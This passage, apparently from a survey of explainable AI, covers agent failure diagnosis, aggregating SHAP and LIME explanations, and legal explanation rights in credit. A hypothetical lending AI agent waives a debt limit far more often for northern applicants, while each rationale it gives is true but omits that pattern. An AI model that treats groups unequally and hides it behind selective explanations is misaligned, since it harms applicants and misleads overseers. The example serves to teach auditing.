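Most of these tools also never test their diagnoses. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* describes judges that only reason about whether a correction would have changed the outcome. A developer who has saved the state of the film run can test the correction by restoring the run to step 16, fixing the comparison and letting the agents continue. If they answer six, the result supports the diagnosis. The developer may need to repeat the test several times, because agents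 do not always behave the same way.

### Finding other cases with the same cause

Diagnosing one failure does not show how common the fault is. To find that out, the developer needs a cohort explanation. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recommended trying such explanations in debugging, for instance on all the cases that a model wrongly puts in a certain class.

For a classifier, the developer can turn the suspected cause into a test. Adebayo and colleagues did this to confirm which of their models relied on a signal. They took images without the signal that the model had not put in the associated class, added the signal, and counted how many changed to that class:

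spurious score = P(model predicts the class after the signal is added | it did not before)

A local explanation shows that the tag may have mattered for one child's X-ray, while the score measures how often adding the tag changes the model's result. A model was treated as faulty if the score was above 0.85 and as sound if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class. The score is useful only if the developer already suspects the signal and can add it to other cases. A printed tag is easy to add, but the type of scanner, which one hip-fracture model had learned to use, is harder to change. Developers can also cluster attributions to look for shared faults that they do not yet suspect.

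Chaduvula and colleagues tried a checklist on 50 runs of an airline customer-service agent. They had GPT-5 mark each trace for six kinds of problem, without telling it whether the run had succeeded. GPT-5 found inconsistent tracking of the task's state, such as relying on out-of-date constraints, in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Runs with this problem succeeded 37.5% of the time, against 73.5% for the others.

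A developer can use this to choose which runs to examine next, but it is weak evidence of a cause. The percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, although the paper elsewhere reports 22 failures and 28 successes. With six kinds of problem and so few runs, one difference of this size could be due to chance. The pattern also did not appear in the paper's other set of tasks, though only two runs in that set succeeded.

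The same paper shows how a global summary can mislead. The researchers trained a simple model to predict success from the six marks and used SHAP to rank the marks by average influence. Incorrect tool use ranked third, almost level with state tracking, but it was more common in successful runs (45%) than in failed ones (32%). A ranking by size of influence does not show that difference. A developer who worked down the list might spend time on errors that the agent usually recovers from. The ranking also could not identify what went wrong in any particular run.

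Automated failure attribution can help at this stage even when individual attributions are unreliable. Zhang and colleagues found that tallies over many failures were more reliable, so a developer could use the tallies to decide which agent to work on first. This helps only if the mistakes are fairly random, since a tool that tends to attribute failures to late steps will produce a tally with the same bias.

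### Changing the system

A change made to fix a failure usually affects many more cases than the developer has examined. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe how the researchers who introduced LIME had crowd workers inspect explanations of ten predictions by a text classifier and mark words that should not have mattered. The researchers deleted those words from the training data and retrained the classifier. They did this three times, and the classifier generalised better after each round. The deletions were based on local explanations, but they changed how the classifier treated every text, including any in which a deleted word was a useful clue.

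Fixes for agents can work in a similar way. Trace2Skill turns lessons from past runs into a skill, a set of written instructions that an agent reuses. Deng and colleagues replaced its analysis of failed runs with DeFA's. They used 100 spreadsheet tasks to improve the skills and another 100 to test them, with two language models and two starting skills for each. Accuracy on the test tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with Trace2Skill's own analysis, and the largest gain was from 63% to 78%. *AgenTracer* (Guibin Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of 4.8–14.2% when existing multi-agent systems received feedback from its failure-attribution model.

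These results suggest that imperfect local diagnoses can still lead to useful changes. In the spreadsheet experiment, the improvement came from combining lessons from many runs into instructions for future tasks. The skill is part of the agent's policy, so a developer who edits it needs to know what the other instructions are and when they apply, which the diagnosis of a single run cannot show.

### Checking for side effects

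A higher average can hide new failures. Xu and Gao compare two methods by counting the cases that only one of them gets right, and a developer can compare two versions of a system in the same way:

change in accuracy = share of cases fixed − share of cases broken

On AFTraj, GPT-4.1 and the word classifier each got 82 of 163 cases right, but both were right on only 36. If they had been the old and new versions of one product, accuracy would have stayed at 50.3% even though the new version failed on 46 cases the old one got right. Likewise, a rise from 63 to 78 correct answers in 100 could mean 15 fixed and none broken, or 25 fixed and 10 broken.

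Diagnosing a failure is mostly testing, but a global explanation can help a developer decide what to test. In Topaz's budget mode, for example, the steps share a budget, so changing the quality sensitivity of one step can change the model assigned to another. A developer who knows this will check every step after editing one, but would have no reason to if they had read only the explanation for the edited step.

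A global explanation cannot replace the tests, because it may leave out small faults. Lertvittayakumorn and Toni discuss FIND, a debugging tool that showed people only global explanations. It worked better on serious faults, such as gender bias in an abusive-language detector, than on less obvious ones, such as those that arise when a product-review classifier is used on a different type of product. A side effect confined to one type of product could be just as hard to see, so the developer should also compare results before and after the change for each group of cases, and get a local explanation for each case that newly fails.

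## What do managers, regulators and affected people need?

Managers decide whether to use a system, which version to run and how strict to make it. These choices depend on how the system performs over many cases. They rarely have to find a fault themselves. A regulator may need to know whether the system treats groups differently. Someone whose loan application fails wants to know why, and what would change the result.

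In *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) recommend identifying the audience, the setting, the possible harm and the legal duties before choosing between global and local explanations. One of their examples is a semi-autonomous car that does not slow down for a cyclist. The engineers who investigate afterwards need a detailed record of the car's decisions. The driver only needs to know that the car has not recognised the cyclist, so she can intervene.

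### Why a trade-off is a property of many decisions

Suppose the lender whose program refused Adams expects 1,000 applications and is considering three possible limits on the debt-to-income ratio. The minimum income stays at £25,000. The lender earns £500 on each repaid loan and loses £4,000 on each default.

| Debt limit | Loans approved | Defaults | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 400 | 12 | £146,000 |
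| 40% | 600 | 30 | £165,000 |
| 50% | 700 | 50 | £125,000 |

Raising the limit from 40% to 50% adds 100 loans. Eighty borrowers repay, which earns £40,000, and 20 default, which costs £80,000. So 40% is the most profitable of the three limits.

Adams has a ratio of 50%, so she would be one of the extra 100. She would probably repay, so refusing her looks harsh when her case is considered alone. The lender refuses her because loans like hers lose £400 on average. That average comes from the whole group of 100, and nobody could work it out just from her application. Likewise, nobody could have identified the best cost setting from a single Topaz assignment.

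### Four forms of global account

A global explanation for a manager can take several forms, and each answers a different question.

| Form | Question it answers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-quality curve | Which setting should we choose? | Who gains and who loses at each setting |
| Ranking of features | What does the system rely on most? | Where the limits lie, and often whether a feature helps or hurts |
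| Table of outcomes by group | Who gets which result? | Why the groups differ |
| Set of rules | What will the system do with a given case? | Whether the decisions are good ones |

The lender's three debt limits are three points on a cost-quality curve. A ranking of features is more useful when there is a problem with the data. If the company that supplies debt figures starts sending them late, a manager who knows that the debt ratio ranks first will treat the delay as urgent. The manager could not learn from the ranking that the limit is 40%.

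A manager can compare a set of rules with the lender's written policy, line by line. This works well if the rules are the program itself. If they are a surrogate with a fidelity of 95%, they will differ from the program's decisions for roughly 50 of the 1,000 applicants, who could all belong to one group.

Regulators may not need rules that explain a system's decisions. Calderon and Reichart point out that a regulator might only have to check that a model performs about equally well for two groups, which does not require knowing the cause of each decision. A table of outcomes by group is enough for this check.

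### How reasonable rationales can hide unequal treatment

Suppose the lender lets an AI agent waive the debt limit for applicants with ratios between 40% and 50%, if something else in the application makes up for the high ratio. Over a year, 100 of these applicants come from the north of the city and 100 from the south. In each district, 60 have held the same job for more than two years.

| Limit waived | North | South |
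|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a long-held job | 60 of 60 | 20 of 60 |
| Other applicants | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| All | 60% | 20% |

When the agent approves a loan, its rationale is that steady employment makes up for a ratio slightly over the limit. When it refuses one, the rationale is that the ratio is above 40%. All 200 rationales are true, and a manager who read them one at a time would probably not object to any of them. But the agent refused 40 southerners with long-held jobs and approved every northerner in the same position. The rationales for those 40 refusals omit the fact that the agent often waives the limit.

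The table does not prove that the agent uses the applicant's district, since the northerners might, for instance, have more savings. Rerunning the 40 refused applications with only the address changed would test whether the address matters, but the agent could also rely on another feature that differs between the districts.

Groups can also fare differently under a rule that the system applies equally to everyone. If 20% of northern applicants and 40% of southern applicants earn less than £25,000, the income floor excludes southern applicants at twice the rate. The refusals are all consistent with one another, and the manager has to decide whether the floor itself is justified.

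### How a good average can hide a bad decision

Suppose the lender's program follows the lending policy in 990 of 1,000 cases. In one of the other ten, the applicant earns £38,000, but the software that scans payslips recorded her income as £3,800. When she complains, the manager cannot simply reply that the program is 99% accurate.

Her local explanation is that an income of £3,800 is below the floor. She can see the error at once, and the trace shows which step introduced it. The manager then needs to look at the cohort of people whose payslips went through the same software. All of this requires the lender to have kept the traces. Beaudouin and colleagues count creating and storing such records among the costs an organisation should weigh against the benefits of explanation.

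### Who uses explanations inside organisations?

Two interview studies from 2020 describe how companies used explanations before large language models became common. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* and found that most explanations went to machine-learning engineers for debugging, while few reached the people affected by the decisions. Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 practitioners for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*. They distinguished people who build models, people who check them and people who use the results. Explanations often helped these people compare their understanding of a model, and built trust between colleagues as well as in the model.

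There is still little direct evidence about managers. Neither study tested whether managers make better choices with a curve, a ranking, a table or a set of rules. Calderon and Reichart discuss what businesses and regulators need, but they rely on published research rather than interviews with managers. They found that non-developers took less interest in a model's internal components than developers did. Nearly half of the papers from outside natural language processing used explanations written in ordinary language. Researchers in other fields wrote most of those papers, so they are weak evidence of what a bank manager would want.

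There is slightly more evidence about the people affected by decisions. Abba Omar, Nahar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy, SHAP, and Anchors*, report that end users tend not to want detailed technical explanations because they expect not to understand them. They care more about whether a model was involved, what data it used and whether outsiders had audited it. These are mostly facts about the whole system, so even someone trying to understand a single decision may want some global information.

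### What can an affected person demand?

Most legal rights to an explanation concern a single decision, while the organisations that build or use a system have a duty to understand it as a whole.

| Law or guidance | Who gets the information | What it covers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The affected person | How the system used their data to reach the result | In force |
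| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The affected person | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Unclear |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation using the system | Accuracy, limitations and how to interpret outputs | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The credit applicant | The main reasons for a refusal | In force |
| California's rules on automated decisions | The consumer | How the system works, and how it handled their case | Businesses must comply by 1 January 2027 |
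| US guidance on model risk | Banks | How well models work, singly and together | Issued in April 2026, not binding |

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. According to the Austrian court that heard the case, the information she received suggested that her credit was good.

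An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought that the agency should disclose its formula, the customer's value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that the customer could check the calculation. The CJEU held instead that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The explanation must let the person understand which of their data the system used, and the complexity of the system is no excuse for not providing one.

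The explanation must also describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", which effectively requires it to be faithful. A surrogate that predicts the decision from data the system never reads would not meet this requirement. The court added that a counterfactual might be enough for a credit profile, if it told the person how far different data would have changed the result. If a company believes the information includes a trade secret, it must tell a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

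This right is meant to let people contest decisions, but it may not help them detect unequal treatment. One of the 40 southerners might be correctly told that she would have got the loan if her ratio had been 40%, without learning that the agent waived the limit for similar people in the north. To find that out, she would need to see other people's results. A data protection authority could obtain them, because the GDPR gives it access to all the personal data it needs for its work.

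#### The EU AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to a "clear and meaningful" explanation when they believe a decision that relies on certain high-risk AI systems harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. According to an unofficial guide, agentliability-eu.pages.dev's *EU AI Act Article 86*, the organisation using the system must provide the explanation, and the right applies even when a person makes the final decision. The right could therefore cover some cases that fall outside the GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions.

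It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. In July 2026 the European Union adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act but left Article 86 unchanged. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the amendments changed it only for specific provisions. On that basis, Article 86 already applies. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk do not apply to credit scoring until 2 December 2027, and until then it is hard to establish that a credit scoring system falls under Article 86.

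The amended Act also has an exception for older systems. If a high-risk system is already in use when the high-risk rules begin to apply, the Act covers it only after a significant change to its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Read literally, the exception means a private lender that keeps an old scoring program unchanged might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86, though it would still have to comply with the GDPR.

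#### The United States

American law required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit long before modern machine learning. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Stating that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

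These explanations can be very brief. The regulation's sample form includes the reason "excessive obligations in relation to income", which would be enough in Adams's case. The lender does not have to tell her that the limit is 40%, so she would learn less than she would from a counterfactual.

The commentary also allows lenders to choose reasons by different methods, which can produce different reasons for the same refusal. A lender may compare the applicant with people who only just passed, or with all applicants. Suppose a scoring system gives an applicant 20 points for income and 10 for debts. People who only just pass average 28 and 22, so she falls furthest short on debts, and they are the main reason for the refusal. All applicants average 40 and 25, so by that comparison the main reason is her income. SHAP values depend on the reference population in the same way.

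California's rules require both global and local explanations. They apply to software that replaces or largely replaces human judgement in significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and healthcare. A business must give people a general description of how the system works before using it on them, and must explain on request how it produced their result. The rules took effect in January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. Much bank lending falls outside the rules because California's privacy law exempts data that federal financial privacy law covers.

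### What must organisations know about the whole system?

An organisation that buys a system cannot explain it without information from the supplier. Article 13 of the AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to provide instructions that help the buyer interpret the system's outputs and that cover accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups. Article 13 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, attributes the delay until these dates partly to late technical standards. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published by then.

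The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes good practice for American banks. The Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued it on 17 April, replacing guidance from 2011. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), they also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

Most of the new guidance is about global questions. It advises banks to compare a model's outputs with what later happened, as the lender did with defaults, and to keep checking as conditions change. When a model's theory is hard to assess, it suggests measures of interpretability or comparisons with other models. It also says business managers should question a model's methods and assumptions, especially when the results are unexpected. Independent experts should review models too, with enough influence to get them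 changed.

Banks should also consider the combined risk of all their models, because several may rely on the same data or assumptions and go wrong together. If the lender's fraud detector used the same payslip scanner as its loan program, the misread income could cause a false fraud alert as well as a refusal. A global explanation of either model alone would not show this.

The guidance has large gaps. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticize these banks simply for failing to follow it, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance excludes simple rule-based software, so it would not cover the lender's original program. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, so it would not cover the agent that waived the debt limit, even though the agent is much harder to explain. A bank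 has to work out its own controls for such systems.

### Can developers write explanations for the public?

These rights are of little use if the people who build automated systems cannot explain those systems clearly. Abba Omar and colleagues tested this ability with 124 students on a graduate course in software engineering and machine learning, most of whom had some work experience as engineers or data scientists. The students had to explain a phone-based device that photographs the eye and grades diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness, from 0 to 4. Each student spent about eight hours designing a global explanation of the system and local explanations of two diagnoses.

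The researchers randomly gave each participant one of six policies to follow. Three were each a single sentence calling for clear and accessible explanations, adapted from the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. The other three added a detailed list of requirements, such as using language that someone with eight years of schooling could read. Within each set, one policy gave human dignity as its purpose, one gave effective collaboration between people and AI, and one gave no purpose.

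| Requirement | Participants who met it |
|---|---|
| Evidence of the model's accuracy | 82% |
| A local explanation that an expert could follow | 68% |
| A general description of the system and the model's role | 61% |
| Explanations that are clear and accessible to end users | 2% |

Most participants were writing for people without technical training. Medical staff were in the intended audience for 81% of them, and patients for 48%. Yet 98% provided an image with highlighted areas, often without explaining how to interpret it, and 63% made the image with anchors, a technique they had practised in class. One participant printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels in a photograph. In their global explanations, 79% reported Cohen's kappa, a statistical measure of agreement that few patients would know.

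The detailed policies made no measurable difference to how clear the explanations were, but they led more participants to mention the system's limitations and how to report harm. Many still left these out. The stated purpose had almost no effect. Participants were also poor judges of their own work. The researchers agreed with only two of the 31 who claimed to have evidence that their language was accessible.

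The 2% figure may be too pessimistic for professional teams. The participants were early in their careers and had no training in talking to patients. Their grade depended on discussing whether they had complied, and they could admit that they had not. The researchers judged the explanations themselves, without testing them on nurses or patients, and acknowledge that they may have been stricter than ordinary users. But the failure was similar under all six policies, so more detailed legal wording alone seems unlikely to solve the problem. Language models can help with plain English, but Van den Bulck and colleagues found that they introduce errors.

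Many participants had useful global information but did not put it where people would need it. Some published tables showing that the model was less reliable for certain groups, but did not warn medical staff to take extra care with those patients. Most did not point out that a grade of 2 was the least likely to be accurate. A patient who receives that grade needs the warning next to her own result, even though the warning is based on testing the model on many other people.

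## How are numerical explanations of single cases combined?

A lender that stores attributions for every application soon has more than anyone can read. To summarize them, developers can average the attributions, show a few selected cases, or group cases with similar explanations. Each method discards different information, so a fault that is hard to see with one may be easy to see with another.

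### Averaging the scores

The simplest summary is a feature's mean score over n cases. If φᵢ is the score in case i, analysts can either keep the signs or drop them:

mean signed attribution = (1/n) × Σ φᵢ

mean absolute attribution = (1/n) × Σ |φᵢ|

If a feature has an attribution of +4 in half the cases and −4 in the other half, its mean signed attribution is 0, the same as for a feature with no effect, but its mean absolute attribution is 4.

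The same thing happens with the lender's simple program. The table sets the other two applicants' SHAP scores beside those for Adams.

| Applicant | Income | Debt ratio | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | +1/6 | −1/2 | −1/3 |
| Brown | −1/2 | +1/6 | −1/3 |
| Clarke | +1/3 | +1/3 | +2/3 |
| Mean signed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute | 1/3 | 1/3 | – |

Both signed means are zero, even though the program uses only these two features. SHAP divides each applicant's difference from the average among the features. Those differences cancel over the whole reference population, so the signed means of all the features must add up to zero.

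The choice matters when analysts use averages to simplify a model. *An Explainable Failure Prediction Framework for Neural Networks in Radio Access Networks* (Papry, Spinnato and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that averages SHAP values and removes features whose average is close to zero. The user decides whether to keep the signs. With signs, the tool would remove the feature that alternates between +4 and −4. In the paper's main application, predicting failures of 5G radio links, weather data contributed little. A network redesigned without the unneeded parts had half as many parameters and predicted failures better. The smaller network's performance is stronger evidence that the removed parts were unnecessary than the averages are.

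Averaging the absolute values of the scores stops positive and negative scores from cancelling out, but it hides whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. Suppose low, normal and high blood pressure are equally common, and a model adds 30 points of risk for low or high pressure and none for normal. The average is 20 points, so the scores, measured from that average, are +10, −20 and +10. The mean absolute score is about 13, which could put blood pressure at the top of a ranking. A reader might then assume that higher pressure always means higher risk.

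Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, use a similar curve to prove that the top-ranked feature can have no overall direction. For models that predict a number, they propose fitting a weighted sum of the features with the highest mean absolute SHAP values to the model's outputs. The resulting table lists each feature's importance and its weight, with a confidence interval for the weight. It also reports how closely the sum reproduces the outputs and how much the weights change when the analyst resamples the cases. Blood pressure would get a weight near zero, and a poor fit would show that a straight line didn't fully capture the model's behaviour. The confidence intervals don't account for the earlier use of SHAP to select the features.

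Averaging can also hide a feature that decides only a few cases. If a feature scores 100 in one case out of 100 and 0 in the others, its mean absolute score is 1. It ranks below a feature that scores 2 every time, even though it decides that one case. If that case is a refusal caused by a misread payslip, a manager reading the ranking has little reason to look for it.

### Comparing several summaries

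In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) argue that developers should not rely on the mean alone, because outliers distort it and it can hide how a model treats a particular group, such as older patients. They suggest comparing the mean with three other statistics. The table shows these statistics for 100 cases with the three features described above.

| Statistic | +4 and −4 alternately | 100 once, otherwise 0 | Always 2 |
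|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute score | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Range (highest minus lowest) | 8 | 100 | 0 |
| Typical range (95th minus 5th percentile) | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of cases in which it scores highest | 99% | 1% | 0% |

For the last statistic, the paper counts how often a feature is among the top three in a case. With only three features, each would always be in the top three, so the table instead shows how often each ranks first, ignoring signs.

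The paper's examples show similar differences. One model used 1994 US census data to predict whether people earned at least $50,000 a year. Capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute score but second by range, because a few people had extreme losses. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute score but was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a lower mean score (0.43, against 0.73 for capital gain) but were in the top three for 34%.

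Okeson and colleagues interviewed ten developers in the summer of 2020, and all of them used rankings by mean absolute score in their work. Seven returned for a session of about an hour. They first saw the standard ranking with plots of the individual scores, and then all four rankings. At each stage they described what the model had learned, how they would explain it to someone outside machine learning, and how they would start debugging it.

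Five of the seven developers discussed looking for disagreements between the rankings. One used a disagreement to trace the high rank of capital gain to outliers. Another, studying a model that predicted the risk of death, followed up on one of the new rankings and found patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which suggested missing or mistyped data.

The developers also became less sure that they understood the model. This may be an improvement, since most of their earlier descriptions had relied on a few highly ranked features. But the study did not test whether the later descriptions were more accurate. Everyone saw the four rankings second, so extra time with the same model could account for some of the change. The most common complaint was that comparing rankings might take too long.

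### Is it safe to drop a feature with a low average?

Analysts often discard features with low mean absolute SHAP values. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) proves that this can be a mistake even if a feature's SHAP value is exactly zero in every case. The paper's counterexample uses data points arranged in a ring, but four loan applicants are enough to show the problem.

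Suppose a model scores applicants by type of contract and branch. The North branch has one permanent and one seasonal worker, and the South branch has one permanent worker and one apprentice. The scores in brackets are those the model would give to combinations that never occur.

| Contract | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 1 | 1 |
| Seasonal | 0 | (4) |
| Apprentice | (4) | 0 |

Among the real applicants, permanent workers score 1 and the others score 0, whichever branch they use. Yet the contract has a SHAP value of zero for all four applicants.

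For the seasonal worker, the calculation starts from the average score of 0.5. Revealing her contract first raises the expected score to 2, because SHAP averages over both branches, including the score of 4 that never occurs. Revealing her branch first raises the expected score to 1.5, and revealing her contract then lowers it to 0. The contract's two effects, +1.5 and −1.5, average to zero. For permanent workers, the effects are +0.5 and −0.5, which also average to zero.

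The branch gets all the credit, with a mean absolute score of 0.5. An analyst who dropped the contract would be left with only the branch, which cannot distinguish the applicants because each branch has one person who scores 1 and one who scores 0.

The cancellation here happens inside each explanation, before anyone averages over cases. *Regional Explanations* (2026) makes the related criticism that SHAP values for single cases can be noisier and less local because the calculation averages over every subset of features, including subsets that predict poorly.

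Bhattacharjee and colleagues address this by shuffling each column of the data separately before calculating SHAP values. Shuffling creates the missing combinations, such as apprentices at the North branch. The contract's mean absolute score rises from 0 to 0.75 when it is calculated over all the combinations, weighted by how common each contract and branch is. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a feature's scores are zero over all such combinations if and only if the model's output never depends on that feature anywhere among them.

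Scores that are small but not zero give a weaker guarantee. Suppose a model has d features and outputs between 0 and 1, and a feature's mean absolute score on the shuffled data is at most ε. Then some function that ignores the feature matches the model with a mean squared error below d²ε. With ten features and an ε of 0.0001, the error is below 0.01. With an ε of 0.01, the limit is 1, which is uninformative because the mean squared error between two functions with outputs between 0 and 1 can never exceed 1. A similar guarantee covers KernelSHAP, the most popular way of approximating SHAP values. The paper still does not recommend SHAP as a first choice for removing features, because better methods exist.

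Another option is to calculate global importance directly. SAGE (Shapley additive global explanations) uses the same mathematics as SHAP, but divides a model's predictive performance among its features instead of dividing each output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that the mathematical properties of these scores do not guarantee that the scores are suitable for choosing which features to keep. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) notes that SAGE can credit features the model doesn't use if they are correlated with features it does use. For example, SAGE might credit savings, which the lender's program never reads.

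### Picking cases to show

Instead of averaging explanations, a developer can show a few of them in full. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a way to choose them called submodular pick. It starts with a matrix W that has a row for each case and a column for each feature. Each entry is the absolute value of the feature's LIME weight in that case. For text, the importance of feature j is the square root of its column total:

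Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ)

A feature is covered if it has a weight above zero in at least one of the chosen cases. The coverage of a set of cases is the total importance of the features it covers. The user sets a budget, B, for the number of explanations to read, and the aim is to find the set of B cases with the greatest coverage.

Suppose LIME has explained four loan decisions. The table keeps the signs, although W does not.

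| Applicant | Income | Debt ratio | Savings | Time in job | Coverage alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −4 | −5 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | −4 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | +4 | +4 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Importance | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | – |

Finding the best set is computationally hard when there are many cases, so the algorithm is greedy and adds the case that increases coverage most at each step. With a budget of two cases, it starts with applicant 1, who covers the debt ratio and savings. Either applicant 2 or applicant 3 would then add 2 to the coverage, while applicant 4 would add nothing. The greedy choice therefore reaches a coverage of 8, whereas the best pair, applicants 2 and 3, covers all four features for a total of 10.

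The greedy algorithm always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. This guarantee depends on submodularity, which means that a case never adds more coverage to a larger set than it would to a smaller set within it. The guarantee applies only to coverage as defined here, and a set with high coverage can still leave out something important.

Applicant 4, for example, is the only one whose debt ratio counted in her favour. But W ignores signs, so her case adds nothing once applicant 1 has covered the debt ratio. One remedy is to give positive and negative weights separate columns. Applicant 4 would then add about 1.4, although she would still be chosen last. With a budget of two, the greedy algorithm would choose applicants 1 and 3, which would now be the best pair.

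Submodular pick can also find a rare case that a mean absolute ranking hides. In the earlier example with 100 cases, the column totals are 400 for the alternating feature, 100 for the rare one and 200 for the constant one, so their importances are 20, 10 and about 14. With a budget of one, the algorithm would choose the only case in which all three features have a weight. A reader who thought this case was typical would greatly overestimate the rare feature's influence.

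Reporting how many cases each example represents would prevent this. Rathore and Tadepalli (2025) do something similar for image classifiers in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*. For each image, they find small sets of regions that preserve at least 90% of the model's confidence when everything else is blurred. They translate these regions into named parts, such as a bird's head and wing. A greedy algorithm builds a list of part combinations by repeatedly selecting the one that accounts for the most images not yet covered. The list is based on 70% of the images, and they report what share of the other 30% each combination covers. The list can't replace the classifier, because the same combination may apply to more than one class.

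Ribeiro and colleagues tested submodular pick by asking crowd workers to choose between two text classifiers. The first was the newsgroup classifier that relied on message headers. Its accuracy fell from 94.0% on its original test data to 57.3% on new web pages. The second was trained without many of the misleading words and scored 88.6% and 69.0% on the same two datasets. Each version of the test had 100 participants, who saw explanations of up to six words for up to six documents. They were much better at identifying the classifier that worked better on the new pages when submodular pick chose the documents than when the choice was random. This is good evidence that submodular pick helps people find widespread faults, but the experiment did not test whether people could find rare ones.

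### Grouping similar explanations

Averaging works particularly badly for images. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a neural network that recognises ships, which may rely on the wheelhouse in one photograph and on the sails or bow in another. The average of its attribution maps merely highlights the centre of the picture.

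Their alternative, spectral relevance analysis, groups similar maps instead of averaging them all:

1. Calculate an attribution map for each image. The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through a model to divide its output among the pixels.
2. Shrink the maps to the same size and shape.
3. Link maps according to their similarity and use the eigenvalues of the resulting network of links to find groups.
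4. Look for a large gap between successive eigenvalues, which indicates well-separated groups, and have a person inspect them.

Suppose there are two pairs of identical maps, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0 between the pairs. The eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian, a matrix built from these similarities, are then 0, 0, 2 and 2. The two zeros followed by a jump indicate two groups. Real maps give less clear results, so the number of groups can be a matter of judgement.

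The researchers applied this to a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. They found four groups of explanations for the label "horse". In one group, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another, on hurdles and other signs of horse riding. In the remaining two, it relied on the same shortcut, a source tag printed as a line of text in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. This shortcut produced two groups because some of the images were portrait and others landscape.

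Clusters only suggest what a model relies on, so the researchers tested the suggestion by changing the images. Removing the tag from horse pictures greatly weakened the classifier's decision. Adding it to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the label from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag barely affected the output of a neural network trained for the same task.

That network had a different fault. It partly recognised aeroplanes by the padding added at the edges to make images square, which for aeroplanes was usually plain blue. The researchers missed this when they inspected attribution maps for all 20 types of object by hand. They found it only after clustering the maps, and then confirmed that changing the padding strongly affected the output.

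Clustering is less reliable when the shortcut is complicated or one group is very small. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found this when they used spectral relevance analysis to label groups of images. They needed the labels because most of the correction methods they tested require knowing which images contain the misleading feature. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, the most consistently effective method, adds altered images to the training data and doesn't need group labels. Very small groups also made it hard to choose between corrected models, because the validation data contained too few examples from those groups.

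### Combining explanations of time series

In a heartbeat recording, the same peak may come slightly earlier in one patient than in another, so averaging the scores at each moment would blur it. *L2GTX* (Mekonnen, Longo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by clustering events (rises, falls, local maxima and local minima) instead of moments.

L2GTX first explains a sample of cases from each class. For each case, it fits a weighted sum as LIME does, but each feature is the number of events in a group of similar events. It then merges similar groups across cases and builds a matrix like the one in submodular pick, with groups of events as the columns. The greedy algorithm selects cases up to a budget. L2GTX then describes each group of events in the selected cases by the mean and standard deviation of its timing, together with duration for rises and falls, or height for maxima and minima.

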